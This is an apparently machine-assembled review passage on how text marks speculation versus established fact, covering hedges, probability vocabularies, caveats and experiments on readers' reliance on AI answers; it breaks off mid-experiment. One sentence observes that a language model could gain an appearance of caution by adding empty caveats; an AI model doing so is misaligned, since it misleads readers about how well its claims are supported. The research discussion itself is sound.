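# Marking speculation and established fact in AI-written text: hedges, fixed vocabularies, sections and citations

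## What are the ways a text can mark speculation, and how is their success measured?

Long answers from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, tend to read smoothly even though some sentences rest on far better evidence than others. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that mix supported statements with unsupported details and vague explanations. In the study, twelve daily users thought aloud while reading such answers and highlighted whatever seemed uncertain. They hesitated over where a doubtful passage began and ended, and both very specific details and vagueness made them suspicious. With nothing in the text marking the doubtful parts, they relied on how the prose felt and what they already knew.

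Human writers face the same problem. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, later concluded that the dossier had left out or understated the uncertainty expressed in the original intelligence assessments (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 2019).

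### One passage in five versions

The passage below is invented, lake included. It contains a settled claim, an inference and a guess, in that order.

> Warm water holds less oxygen than cold water. The fish that died in Lake Tessen last August suffocated in the heatwave. Fertiliser running off the new golf course made the die-off worse.

Suppose the writer took the first sentence from a textbook. The second is based on the county's water log, which shows hot water and almost no oxygen on the two days before the fish floated up, though nobody examined the fish. The third is based only on the course having opened that spring and the general knowledge that fertiliser feeds algae and decaying algae use up oxygen. A reader could not guess any of this from the wording. Here is the same passage with five kinds of marking.

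| Marking | How the passage reads |
|---|---|
| Inline hedges | Warm water holds less oxygen than cold water. The fish that died in Lake Tessen last August probably suffocated in the heatwave. Fertiliser running off the new golf course may have made the die-off worse. |
| Fixed vocabulary | Warm water holds less oxygen than cold water. It is very likely (80–95 per cent) that the fish that died in Lake Tessen last August suffocated in the heatwave. There is a roughly even chance (45–55 per cent) that fertiliser running off the new golf course made the die-off worse. |
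| Separate section | *Findings:* Warm water holds less oxygen than cold water. The fish that died in Lake Tessen last August suffocated in the heatwave. *Speculation:* Fertiliser running off the new golf course made the die-off worse. |
| Citations | Warm water holds less oxygen than cold water. *Source: a textbook on lakes.* The fish that died in Lake Tessen last August suffocated in the heatwave. *Source: county water log.* Fertiliser running off the new golf course made the die-off worse. |
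| Claim labels | *Established:* Warm water holds less oxygen than cold water. *Inferred:* The fish that died in Lake Tessen last August suffocated in the heatwave. *Speculative:* Fertiliser running off the new golf course made the die-off worse. |

The versions differ in what they let the writer express. With only two sections, there is no separate place for the inference, so here it appears among the findings and looks as well established as the physics. In the version with citations, the first two sentences are also cited in the same way, although the log records oxygen levels and the writer inferred the cause of death. The guess has no citation, and readers have to notice that it is missing.

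### Speculation and the words for marking it

Speculation here means a claim made without enough evidence to establish it, whether or not it is likely to be true. An established fact is a claim the available evidence supports well enough for informed people to treat as settled.

Some philosophers of science would object to this evidence-based definition. They consider a hypothesis speculative when its purpose is to be productive, by opening a line of research, giving experimenters a basis for designing a test, showing that something is possible, or connecting two bodies of knowledge. Speculative hypotheses often have weak evidence, but that isn't what makes them speculative, since a well-supported hypothesis can serve the same purpose. The main argument for this account is that nearly every scientific result goes somewhat beyond its evidence, so the evidence-based definition would make almost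 all of science speculative to some degree, and the word would give little guidance. A defender of that definition can answer that whether a claim has support and what the claim is for are separate questions, and that it helps to settle the first before asking the second.

The evidence-based definition seems more useful to someone reading an AI answer, because that reader mostly wants to know what to believe. But the rival account explains why deleting every guess would be a poor remedy, because only the golf-course sentence, of the three, gives the county something new to test.

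A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "I think". A booster, such as "clearly", strengthens it. In 1973 the linguist George Lakoff argued that membership of a category is often a matter of degree and that hedges make things "fuzzier" or "less fuzzy". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes his work as its starting point. Later work put more weight on the writer's motives. In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) say that writers hedge because they doubt a claim or because they worry about how readers will take it, a reason unrelated to evidence.

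Hedge counts are hard to interpret. Jiang and Hyland compared 145 essays by British students with 145 on the same topics by GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The students used 21.25 hedges per thousand words and the model used 7.46. But the students also used about three times as many boosters (9.88 per thousand words against 3.05). They used more stance markers overall than published research articles do, which Jiang and Hyland suggest may partly reflect inexperience. These counts don't show whether the hedges fell on the doubtful claims.

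It can be unclear which claim a hedge covers. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) notes that researchers who annotate scientific text ask whether a statement expresses uncertainty and which proposition the uncertainty affects. In "the fish probably suffocated because fertiliser fed the algae", the doubt could be about whether the fish suffocated, whether fertiliser fed the algae, or whether one caused the other.

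An inline hedge appears in the sentence that makes the claim, in words the writer chooses. A fixed vocabulary is a closed list of hedging terms with stated meanings, like the bands in the table, which come from US intelligence analysis. Van der Bles and colleagues rank nine ways of expressing uncertainty by precision, from a full probability distribution down to an explicit denial that uncertainty exists. Predefined categories rank fourth and free verbal qualifiers fifth. The unmarked lake passage belongs to the eighth, which is not mentioning uncertainty.

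The other three versions use structural markers: sections, labels, highlights and citations that signal how well established a claim is. A heading can do this because it doesn't have to name a topic. Lemarié, Lorch and Péry-Woodley (2012) point out in *Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing* that "Introduction" states the purpose of the text below it. A "Speculation" heading would do the same. The paper adds that most psychological experiments on headings have used ones that name the topic. The known benefits for memory may therefore not carry over to headings that state a purpose.

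### Probability, evidence and source

Markers often fail to distinguish three properties of a claim: how probable it is, how good the evidence for it is, and whether the writer found it in a source or inferred it.

Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns a claim itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the knowledge behind it. Their example is a coin that someone has flipped and covered. For an ordinary coin, the probability of heads is one half, and that figure is about as secure as a probability can be. If the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads, so the basis for saying one half is also in doubt. Similarly, a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain can rest on excellent measurements and a well-tested model, which makes it well founded even though rain is improbable.

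A guess can also be probable. Someone who knows lakes in general but has never taken a sample from Lake Tessen would still be speculating if they put the golf-course claim at 70 per cent, even though they might well be right.

Institutions can confuse readers when they use one scale to convey several things. The International Agency for Research on Cancer sorts substances by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer, using terms such as "probably carcinogenic". Processed meat and cigarettes are both in its top category because the evidence for each is similarly strong. The category does not show how much cancer each one causes, and van der Bles and colleagues report that this has led to considerable public confusion. The word "probably" also has no numerical meaning in the scale.

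A text can also mark whether a claim comes from a source or from the writer's own inference. This is separate from how well supported the claim is, since a source may be only a rumour and an inference may be nearly certain. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. Analysts must also give the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement, and they may not put a degree of likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

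Each version of the lake passage marks only some of these distinctions. The percentages give the probability but not the evidence. The citations give the source, but a reader would have to open the water log to learn how well it supports the sentence. The labels depend entirely on their definitions, because "inferred" describes a claim's source while "established" describes the evidence for it. "May have" could mean that the probability is low, that the evidence is thin, or that the writer is being polite.

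### What the experiments measure

Mei and colleagues divide the reader's work into interpreting a possible uncertainty, evaluating it and deciding what to do about it. Experiments on markers test different steps, and a marker that succeeds at one step may still fail at the next.

Readers first have to notice a marker, which researchers can test by asking them which claims had one. Readers then have to understand what the writer meant by it. If a writer means 60 per cent by "likely" and the reader takes it as 85 per cent, the reader has misread a marker they noticed. AI text can fail in another way, because the model's internal confidence, the confidence its words express and the confidence readers perceive can all differ. A reader might understand "very likely" perfectly and still be misled because the model's own confidence did not justify the phrase.

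The next measures are belief in the claim and trust in the writer or system, usually measured with rating scales. Reliance concerns behaviour, specifically whether the reader acts on the answer or checks it. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance directly. Its 25 participants saw questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of an answer from an AI agent called Marvin, and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. Nearly nine in ten relied on Marvin after a booster such as "I'm certain it's", while about nine in ten chose to look the answer up after a hedge. An unmarked statement drew nearly as much reliance as a booster. These figures probably overstate the effect of markers in ordinary reading, because participants never saw an actual answer and were unlikely to know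 the capitals, so they had almost nothing but the marker to go on.

Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of decisions by keeping a score over fifty rounds. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a person who always or never relied on Marvin would finish on zero. To score above zero, participants had to use the markers. In one version, Marvin attached boosters to five wrong answers during the first twenty rounds. Scores fell and stayed lower in the later rounds, even though the markers were accurate again.

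### The discernment gap

Belief and trust are easy to lower. A warning on every sentence would probably do it, and readers would be no wiser about which sentences deserved the warning. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, therefore argue against judging an intervention by false content alone. A drop in belief there could mean better judgement, or it could mean general suspicion. They recommend showing people a mix of true and false claims and comparing the averages:

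discernment gap = mean belief in true claims − mean belief in false claims

Suppose readers rate how much they believe each claim from 0 to 10. Without a marker, true claims average 8 and false claims average 6, a gap of 2. With the marker, the averages fall to 6 and 4. Readers doubt both kinds of claim more, but the gap is still 2, so they can tell them apart no better than before. If the average for true claims had fallen only to 7, the gap would have grown to 3.

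Different changes can produce the same gap, so Guay and colleagues want researchers to report the two averages as well. They also note that subtraction gives equal weight to a point of lost belief in a truth and a point of belief in a falsehood. Researchers who disagree with this weighting can use another, provided they commit to it before running the experiment. Some studies use shares instead of ratings. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), for example, subtracts the proportion of false headlines that people believe from the proportion of true headlines they believe.

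The gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones can shrink solely because belief in the true claims falls. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, briefed language models on common persuasion tactics and had them rate claims from 1 to 7 while playing survey respondents. With one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Belief in true claims dropped from 5.26 to 4.82, while belief in false ones did not fall. Reminding the model that persuasive language does not make a claim false reversed this drop. Among 749 human participants, belief in true claims was practically the same under every briefing.

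The gap between average ratings of true and false claims can also change when raters' ability to tell them apart does not. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) modelled raters who were equally able to separate true from false but used a seven-point scale differently. The gap was 0.997 for raters who spread their answers over the whole scale and 2.180 for those who mostly answered 1 or 7. This could matter a good deal for hedges, which might draw ratings toward the middle and shrink the gap while readers rank the claims just as well as before.

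Higham and colleagues prefer to measure the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 for pure guessing. Across their modelled raters, AUC changed by only 0.019. The choice of measure can change whether a result is statistically significant. In the human experiment by Guo and colleagues, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points, which was not significant, but it also raised AUC from 76 to 80 per cent, which was just significant.

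The gap between readers' average belief in true claims and in false ones is also an imperfect measure of how well speculation is marked, because it groups claims by truth while markers group them by evidence, and some speculation is true. Suppose readers see ten established claims, all true, and ten speculations, five of them true. They start by believing all twenty at 8 out of 10, and good markers lower their belief in the speculations to 5. Average belief falls to 7 for true claims and to 5 for false ones, so the gap grows from 0 to 2. If the test includes only the ten speculations, both averages fall from 8 to 5 and the gap stays at 0, although the markers worked just as well. An experiment that leaves out established claims can therefore miss a marker's benefit entirely.

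## Do readers notice hedges written into sentences?

In the hedged version of the lake passage, only "probably" and "may have" mark the speculation. A reader who wants to know what killed the fish could easily miss both. Linguists have suspected since the 1990s that many readers overlook such hedges.

### The lexical invisibility hypothesis

The suspicion that readers overlook hedges began with questionnaires. Students asked whether a course was "fairly useful" may answer only whether it was useful. In *Intensifiers and hedges in questionnaire items and the lexical invisibility hypothesis*, Low (1996) had undergraduates in York think aloud about such items. The hypothesis is that respondents usually don't notice hedges or extreme intensifiers, and so don't respond to them.

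In 2000 Hyland tested whether readers notice hedges in academic prose. Cantonese-speaking undergraduates read a short passage about language learning that was full of hedges and boosters, then judged whether the writer was "completely certain", "fairly sure" or "uncertain" about each of 15 statements. In think-aloud sessions, 14 undergraduates generally paid attention to the boosters, but the hedges seemed less visible to them. They mostly judged the writer's certainty from the content words, which often led them to the wrong answer.

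*Learners’ Awareness of Hedges and Boosters in Academic Discourse* (Đorđević, Vesić Pavlović and Pavlović, 2026) reports a larger study of the same kind. In it, 91 agriculture students in Belgrade read 15 English sentences modelled on crop-science papers. They chose one of the same three levels of certainty, or "I don't know", and then named the word they had based their choice on. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.73 for sentences with boosters, 0.53 for hedges of probability such as "presumably", and 0.31 for hedges of possibility such as "may". Picking one of the three levels at random would score about 0.33.

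The students' explanations complicate this apparently strong evidence that readers don't notice hedges. For one of the possibility sentences, 71 per cent of the master's students and 80 per cent of the bachelor's students named the right word as their clue. Yet none of the master's students and only a tenth of the bachelor's students judged the writer "uncertain". Most chose "fairly sure". They had noticed the hedge but thought it expressed more confidence than the researchers thought it did. Students were more likely to miss the word "potential". Only 7 per cent of the master's students and 27 per cent of the bachelor's students picked it out, and more than half of each group thought the writer was completely certain.

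The high score for boosters may also be misleading, because a student who ignores every marker and assumes that scientists are sure of what they write will get all the booster sentences right. Something like this seems to have happened with one booster sentence, where 81 per cent of the master's students correctly chose "completely certain" but only 36 per cent could point to the word that showed it.

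Most of the Belgrade students had elementary or intermediate English, and those with better English did better (a correlation of 0.30), so we can't tell from the scores how often fluent readers miss a hedge. But the researchers also asked outright how certain the writer was, which probably made the hedges easier to spot than in ordinary reading. The small samples do show that a reader can fail either by overlooking a hedge or by misjudging its strength. Đorđević and colleagues also found that lessons on hedges made no visible difference. The master's students, who had taken such lessons, scored 7.7 out of 15, and the bachelor's students, who had not, scored 7.6.

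Writers don't always recognise their own hedges. In a 2005 study by Lewin, which Đorđević and colleagues describe, authors marked the expressions they had used to tone down claims in their own papers, but missed many that linguists class as hedges. PhD students who marked the same texts agreed with the linguists more often than the authors did.

### A single word or a whole sentence

Better evidence about fluent readers comes from experiments with news about statistics. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed people in Britain short articles and asked how uncertain they thought a figure was. In one article, unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Writing "an estimated 116,000" left the ratings practically unchanged. Putting "around" before a migration figure in another experiment also had practically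 no effect.

A full statement that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower" worked much better. In the first experiment, with 1,122 participants, it raised perceived uncertainty by 1.17 standard deviations (d = 1.17), while a numerical range raised it by 0.45. By convention, psychologists call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

The researchers repeated part of the test on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment. Adding "an estimated" raised perceived uncertainty from 3.31 to 3.41, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Adding both the word and a range ("between 3.7% and 4.1%") raised it to 3.56, a reliable but small effect (d = 0.19). Readers may have overlooked "estimated", or they may have seen it and taken it for granted, since official figures usually are estimates. The ratings can't distinguish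 between these explanations, but in either case the writer has failed to convey doubt.

Even with the full statement, readers noticed that the figure was uncertain but not how uncertain it was. When van der Bles and colleagues replaced "somewhat" in "somewhat higher or lower" with "slightly" or "a lot", and narrowed or widened the numerical ranges to match, perceived uncertainty did not change significantly.

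Readers also noticed caveats in science news. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested caveats, which they define as whole sentences or longer passages expressing caution. Participants read nine shortened press releases. Some ended with a general caveat saying that more research was needed, and others added a specific reason, for example that the laboratory task had been very simple. On a 0–100 scale of how confident the researchers seemed, the general caveat lowered ratings by about 14 points (d = 0.90) and the specific one by about 19 (d = 1.18). Neither made the stories less interesting or harder to understand.

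In the next experiment, the researchers wrote nonsense caveats, which began with a phrase such as "One caveat to the findings, however, is that" and continued with a technical detail that did not limit the findings. These still lowered perceived confidence by about 6 points (d = 0.21). The same detail had no such effect when it followed "In an exciting development". So readers respond partly to the announcement of a caveat, regardless of its content. A language model could presumably get some of the same effect by adding empty cautions to its answers.

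These conditions favoured the caveat, because it came last and the question followed immediately. The effect fell to d = 0.36 with longer, complete press releases. The question was also about the researchers' confidence, so a reader could judge them cautious and still believe the finding.

Van der Bles and colleagues likewise concluded in their 2019 review that caveats and reports of expert disagreement typically make readers see a science as more uncertain, although an experiment on nanotechnology was an exception.

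Caveats do not appear to make press releases less likely to get news coverage. In a mock newsroom, Bott and colleagues asked 29 journalism students to decide which of a set of press releases deserved a story, and caveats made no difference to their choices. *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with real press releases, also found no evidence that caveats reduced coverage. When a press release stated whether the study could show cause and effect, 20 per cent of the resulting news stories did too. News stories had almost never done this before.

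Readers do sometimes notice single-word hedges. In *Generics in science communication*, laypeople and scientists judged that generic claims ("the drug improves sleep") applied more widely than claims hedged with "might" or written in the past tense ("the drug improved sleep"). They could not have judged the "might" claims differently without noticing the word. The result may differ from the one for "estimated" because "might" alters the main verb, or because the question was about the scope of the claim. The experiments don't settle which.

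### Voice, position and strength

Whether readers notice a hedge also seems to depend on its wording and position. In an older experiment, researchers added hedges to passages from a science textbook and a social studies textbook. The hedges were personal ("I think") or impersonal ("it seems"), mild or strong, and placed in the first half of the passage, the second half or both. Readers learned most when the hedges were personal, mild and in the second half.

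The experiment measured how much people learned from a passage, so it doesn't show how best to mark speculation. Someone who had read the lake passage could score well on such a test by recalling that golf-course fertiliser made the die-off worse, even if they had forgotten that the passage said only that it "may have". A mild hedge might even help learning because it interferes less with the claim, in which case the best hedge for learning could be poor at separating guesses from facts. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers which statements the author had presented as doubtful.

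Voice also matters for boosters. In experiments, people judged statements with "it is certain" to be more accurate than statements with "I am certain". They also thought climate predictions had more agreement behind them when stated without any claim of certainty. Readers can apparently take a claim of certainty as a sign of personal judgement, which might be one reason they put so much faith in plain statements.

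### Hedges in answers from AI systems

The most detailed experiment on hedges in AI text is by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They recruited 404 people in the United States to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI help. The other three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, with links to sources. These answers were lightly edited from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

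One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the second, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", instead of "Yes" or "No". In the third, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was the same with or without the hedge. Because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

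| Answers shown | Agreed with the system | Confidence in its answers (1–5) | Own answer correct | Willing to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | – | 74.2% | – |

All four differences between the group that saw first-person hedges and the group that saw unhedged answers were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges changed agreement, confidence and accuracy in the same direction as first-person hedges, but not significantly. People with no AI were the most accurate. Of these, 93 per cent searched the internet, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw unhedged answers. The researchers had arranged for the system to be wrong half the time, which put it at a disadvantage in this comparison.

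The hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong, but they seem to have helped by prompting people to check. Participants were less likely to say they had based their decision on the system's answer when it had a hedge, and those who saw first-person hedges more often said they had done their own search (34 per cent, against 23 per cent without a hedge). Checking corrected more errors than it introduced. With first-person hedges, accuracy rose from 43.6 to 52.0 per cent where the system was wrong and fell from 92.2 to 89.2 per cent where it was right. With impersonal hedges, both the gain (32.8 to 48.0 per cent) and the loss (94.8 to 83.1 per cent) were larger.

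The two wordings also seem to have worked differently. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 32.8 per cent in the impersonal group and 33.0 per cent in the group that never saw hedges. First-person hedges may therefore have made people more careful with all of the system's answers, including those without a hedge. Impersonal hedges seem to have affected mainly the answers they were attached to, which is closer to what a marker of speculation should do. But this comparison rests on an exploratory analysis of eight questions and needs a direct test.

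When asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges thought it had been unable to answer the question. A few had other theories, including that the company wanted to avoid liability. Someone who attributes a hedge to liability has noticed it but still has no reason to check the answer.

The study is good evidence that people notice a hedge when it opens the answer to a question they have to decide. It doesn't show that they would notice "may have" in the ninth sentence of a long explanation. Hedges were even easier to notice in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with Marvin.

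How much people rely on hedged and boosted answers also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave the same kind of task to people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each language. After a booster, people relied on the answer 66 per cent of the time in English and 79 per cent in Japanese. The Japanese-English bilinguals also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. French and German hedges worked about as well as English ones.

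Japanese speakers routinely use expressions like "I think" and "maybe", so a hedge in Japanese may be a weaker sign of real doubt. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to include markers of confidence, 59 per cent of its Japanese markers were weak ones, compared with about 4 per cent in English. The extra hedges didn't protect readers, because the readers discounted them. The researchers also estimated the chance of someone relying on a wrong answer that contained a booster (a marker of strong confidence) by multiplying how often people relied on boosters by how often GPT-4o's boosted answers were wrong. The chance was 7.5 per cent in English and 11.7 per cent in Japanese. If Japanese readers discount hedges because they are so common, English readers might also learn to ignore hedges from an AI system that hedged everything. But the comparison is between languages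 with different customs, so it can't show how one group of readers would adapt over time.

More experiments on the wording of AI answers have followed, and Mei and colleagues cite work linking expressed uncertainty to trust, reliance, agreement and performance. Expressing uncertainty doesn't always make people more cautious. In a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee, which Rathi and colleagues cite, a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. A hedge can make a system seem more honest, which may lead people to believe it more.

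### What readers remember later

A reader might notice that fertiliser "may have" made the die-off worse and two days later remember only that it did. *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* describes four studies in which participants read statements with qualifiers ranging from "certain" to "impossible". Two days later, they rated those statements as more likely to be true than new ones mixed in with them, even in studies where every qualifier had cast doubt on the statement. Three further studies suggested that the effect did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers. Statements are easier to read the second time, and people seem to take that ease as a sign of truth.

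This is probably the most worrying result in the literature for anyone who relies on hedges. It suggests that readers who see a guess printed with a warning can find it more believable two days later than if the text had left it out.

*In Case of Doubt for the Speculation?* reports six experiments with partly conflicting results. People read news headlines that explained an event either as fact or as speculation still under investigation. Both versions increased belief in the explanation by the same amount. But in memory tests, people's typical mistake was to remember a fact as speculation, so they had not simply forgotten the markers of doubt.

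The two sets of experiments found memory errors in opposite directions. One difference is that the news readers had to remember how a headline had presented an explanation, while the other participants rated how true a statement seemed, and a statement can feel familiar to someone who doesn't remember its wording. In both sets, the qualifier did little to reduce belief in the doubtful claims. If people also remember some facts as guesses, errors in both directions blur the distinction between established and speculative claims.

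Tentative wording seems to affect people as they read. In an experiment on science articles, readers reread tentative conclusions more often when the evidence justified firm ones, and they recalled the evidence just as well. They had more trouble with articles that inferred causation from correlation, and recalled the evidence in those less well. So a reader may remember an overconfident conclusion and forget the weak study behind it, which is a reason to hedge even if readers may not remember the hedge.

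### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Writers and companies may avoid hedges because they expect to lose the reader's trust. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, they found that a full sentence admitting uncertainty moderately lowered trust in the number (d = −0.55) and lowered trust in its source much less (d = −0.21). A numerical range lowered trust in the number only slightly (d = −0.15) and trust in the source hardly at all (d = −0.03). In the BBC experiment, neither the word "estimated" nor the range had a detectable effect on either kind of trust.

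Van der Bles and colleagues point out that readers who had assumed an uncertain figure was exact ought to trust it a little less. Loss of trust in the source is a more serious concern, and the evidence on it is mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* covers two later studies in which a general statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the information both times, but lowered trust in the source only once. The paper advises against replacing a known range with a phrase like "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

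Research on health and science news is generally more encouraging. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, reviewed experiments on both caveats and single hedging words. In a 2008 study by Jensen, college students read news articles about cancer research. When the scientist who had done the research acknowledged its limits, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy. A replication with people in shopping malls found the benefit only for the journalist. Several studies of words such as "might" and "could" found no effect on trust in the source. Another study, by Durik and colleagues, found that colloquial hedges like "sort of" gave a worse impression of the writer, while professional ones like "may" did not. The colloquial hedges had this effect only among people who scored lower on scientific reasoning.

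There are exceptions to the general pattern. In an experiment on long COVID, a scientist who called the study's own estimate "of limited significance" lost some trust, although ratings of the scientist's competence and integrity held up. Ratcliff (2024) noted that earlier research had mostly found neutral or favourable effects when writers disclosed that evidence was preliminary, and tested whether this held for COVID-19 preprints, which are papers released before other scientists have reviewed them. Gretton and Mastroianni list Ratcliff's study among the exceptions.

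Part of the conflict may come from who does the hedging. Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, summarises a 2022 article by Ratcliff and Wicke in which describing research as certain or uncertain made little difference to trust. Readers saw researchers who disclosed the uncertainty themselves as more objective, but trusted the study less when outside scientists raised it. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which conflicting messages about red meat and cancer also reduced trust in scientists, compared with consistent ones.

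In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges made people less willing to use an AI system but didn't change how trustworthy they believed it was. Impersonal hedges had no measurable negative effect on either. These results don't neatly fit the closest comparison, which is a researcher admitting a limit. The system expressed doubt about half its answers, more than most scientists do in a news story, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". The frequency of hedges could matter as much as whether they are in the first person.

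A confident claim can also reduce trust later if it turns out to be wrong. In a 2022 experiment by Batteux and colleagues, people read a government message about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than the message had indicated. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among those who had been told about the uncertainty in the first message. A single-session experiment in which participants never learn that a claim was wrong will miss this benefit of hedging, as well as any harm that builds up slowly. Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on whether trust changes when people hear about uncertainty repeatedly, as daily chatbot users do.

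## Does a fixed vocabulary make readers understand hedges alike?

Many of the Belgrade students noticed a hedge but still thought the writer was more certain than the researchers did. A more visible hedge wouldn't have helped them, because they misjudged how much doubt the word expressed. A fixed vocabulary is meant to prevent this, usually by tying each hedge to a range of probabilities. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have used such vocabularies for years, and most of the experiments test the ones they use.

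### A serious possibility

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for such estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, so even the people who wrote the estimate had understood the phrase differently.

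Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, began by listing eleven phrases and attaching odds to each. They soon gave this up because their information could not support such fine distinctions and the words could not have conveyed them. Next they started from the numbers and settled on five steps. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. The lower three steps were "chances about even" (50), "probably not" (30) and "almost certainly not" (7). They kept "possible" off the scale and reserved it for events to which analysts could not assign odds. Analysts were not to modify the word, which ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility".

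Some people laughed at the scheme, some were indifferent, and some resisted it on principle. Kent called those who resisted "poets". They wanted to keep phrases like "may well", which suggest some likelihood when the writer lacks the evidence for "probably". Kent thought such phrases let a writer hint at odds without taking responsibility for them, but he conceded that many readers were poets too and might miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose the word.

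Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* tested how much people agreed on what such expressions meant without an official scale. It reported answers from 240 intelligence analysts, who gave a percentage for each of 41 expressions, and from 63 policy officers, who had a simpler questionnaire. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 per cent of people answered within ten points of the most common answer. "Probably" easily met that threshold, with 90 per cent of analysts and 86 per cent of policy officers in that range. "Possibly" and "serious possibility" fell short, with only 53 and 49 per cent of analysts in range. Agreement on verbs such as "we believe" and "suggests" was little better.

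The survey was informal, and people who disliked putting numbers on words may not have returned the form. But it suggests that a fixed vocabulary could help simply by steering writers away from the vaguest phrases, since readers already roughly agree on what "probably" means.

### The scales in use now

ODNI's directive gives US analysts a seven-step probability scale with two interchangeable terms for each step, such as "likely" and "probable". Analysts who mix the two sets of terms in one document have to explain that they mean the same thing. NATO's scale has five steps. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale.

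| Term | US intelligence | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest step | 1–5% | below 10% | below 1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | – | below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 10–40% | below 33% |
| About even | 45–55% | 40–60% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–90% | above 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | – | above 90% |
| Highest step | 95–99% | above 90% | above 99% |

An event with a 58 per cent chance is "likely" on the scale US analysts use and about even on NATO's. A reader who has learned one scale can therefore misread a text that uses another, so writers have to name the scale they use.

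The IPCC's ranges also overlap. "Likely" covers everything above 66 per cent, including probabilities the panel could also call "very likely" or "virtually certain". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that this is unintuitive. Many readers would assume that "likely" stops at 90 per cent, because a scientist with grounds for "very likely" would have written that instead.

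People use phrases such as "a good chance" in a graded way, without clear cut-offs. In *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022) found that a computer model with sharp thresholds explained this behaviour as well as one with graded meanings, provided it allowed for speakers' mental limits and their aims in speaking. The lack of clear cut-offs may therefore come from how people use the phrases, and a scale with fixed limits needn't conflict with what they mean.

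### Four ways to show readers the scale

Wintle and colleagues tested whether access to the US scale helps. Their 924 participants, just over half of them in Australia, had earlier signed up to hear about a larger research project. Each read eight sentences, taken from US intelligence reports, that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One sentence said the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant.

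One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to the full table of ranges. A third could hover over a phrase to see its range in a small pop-up box. The last group saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

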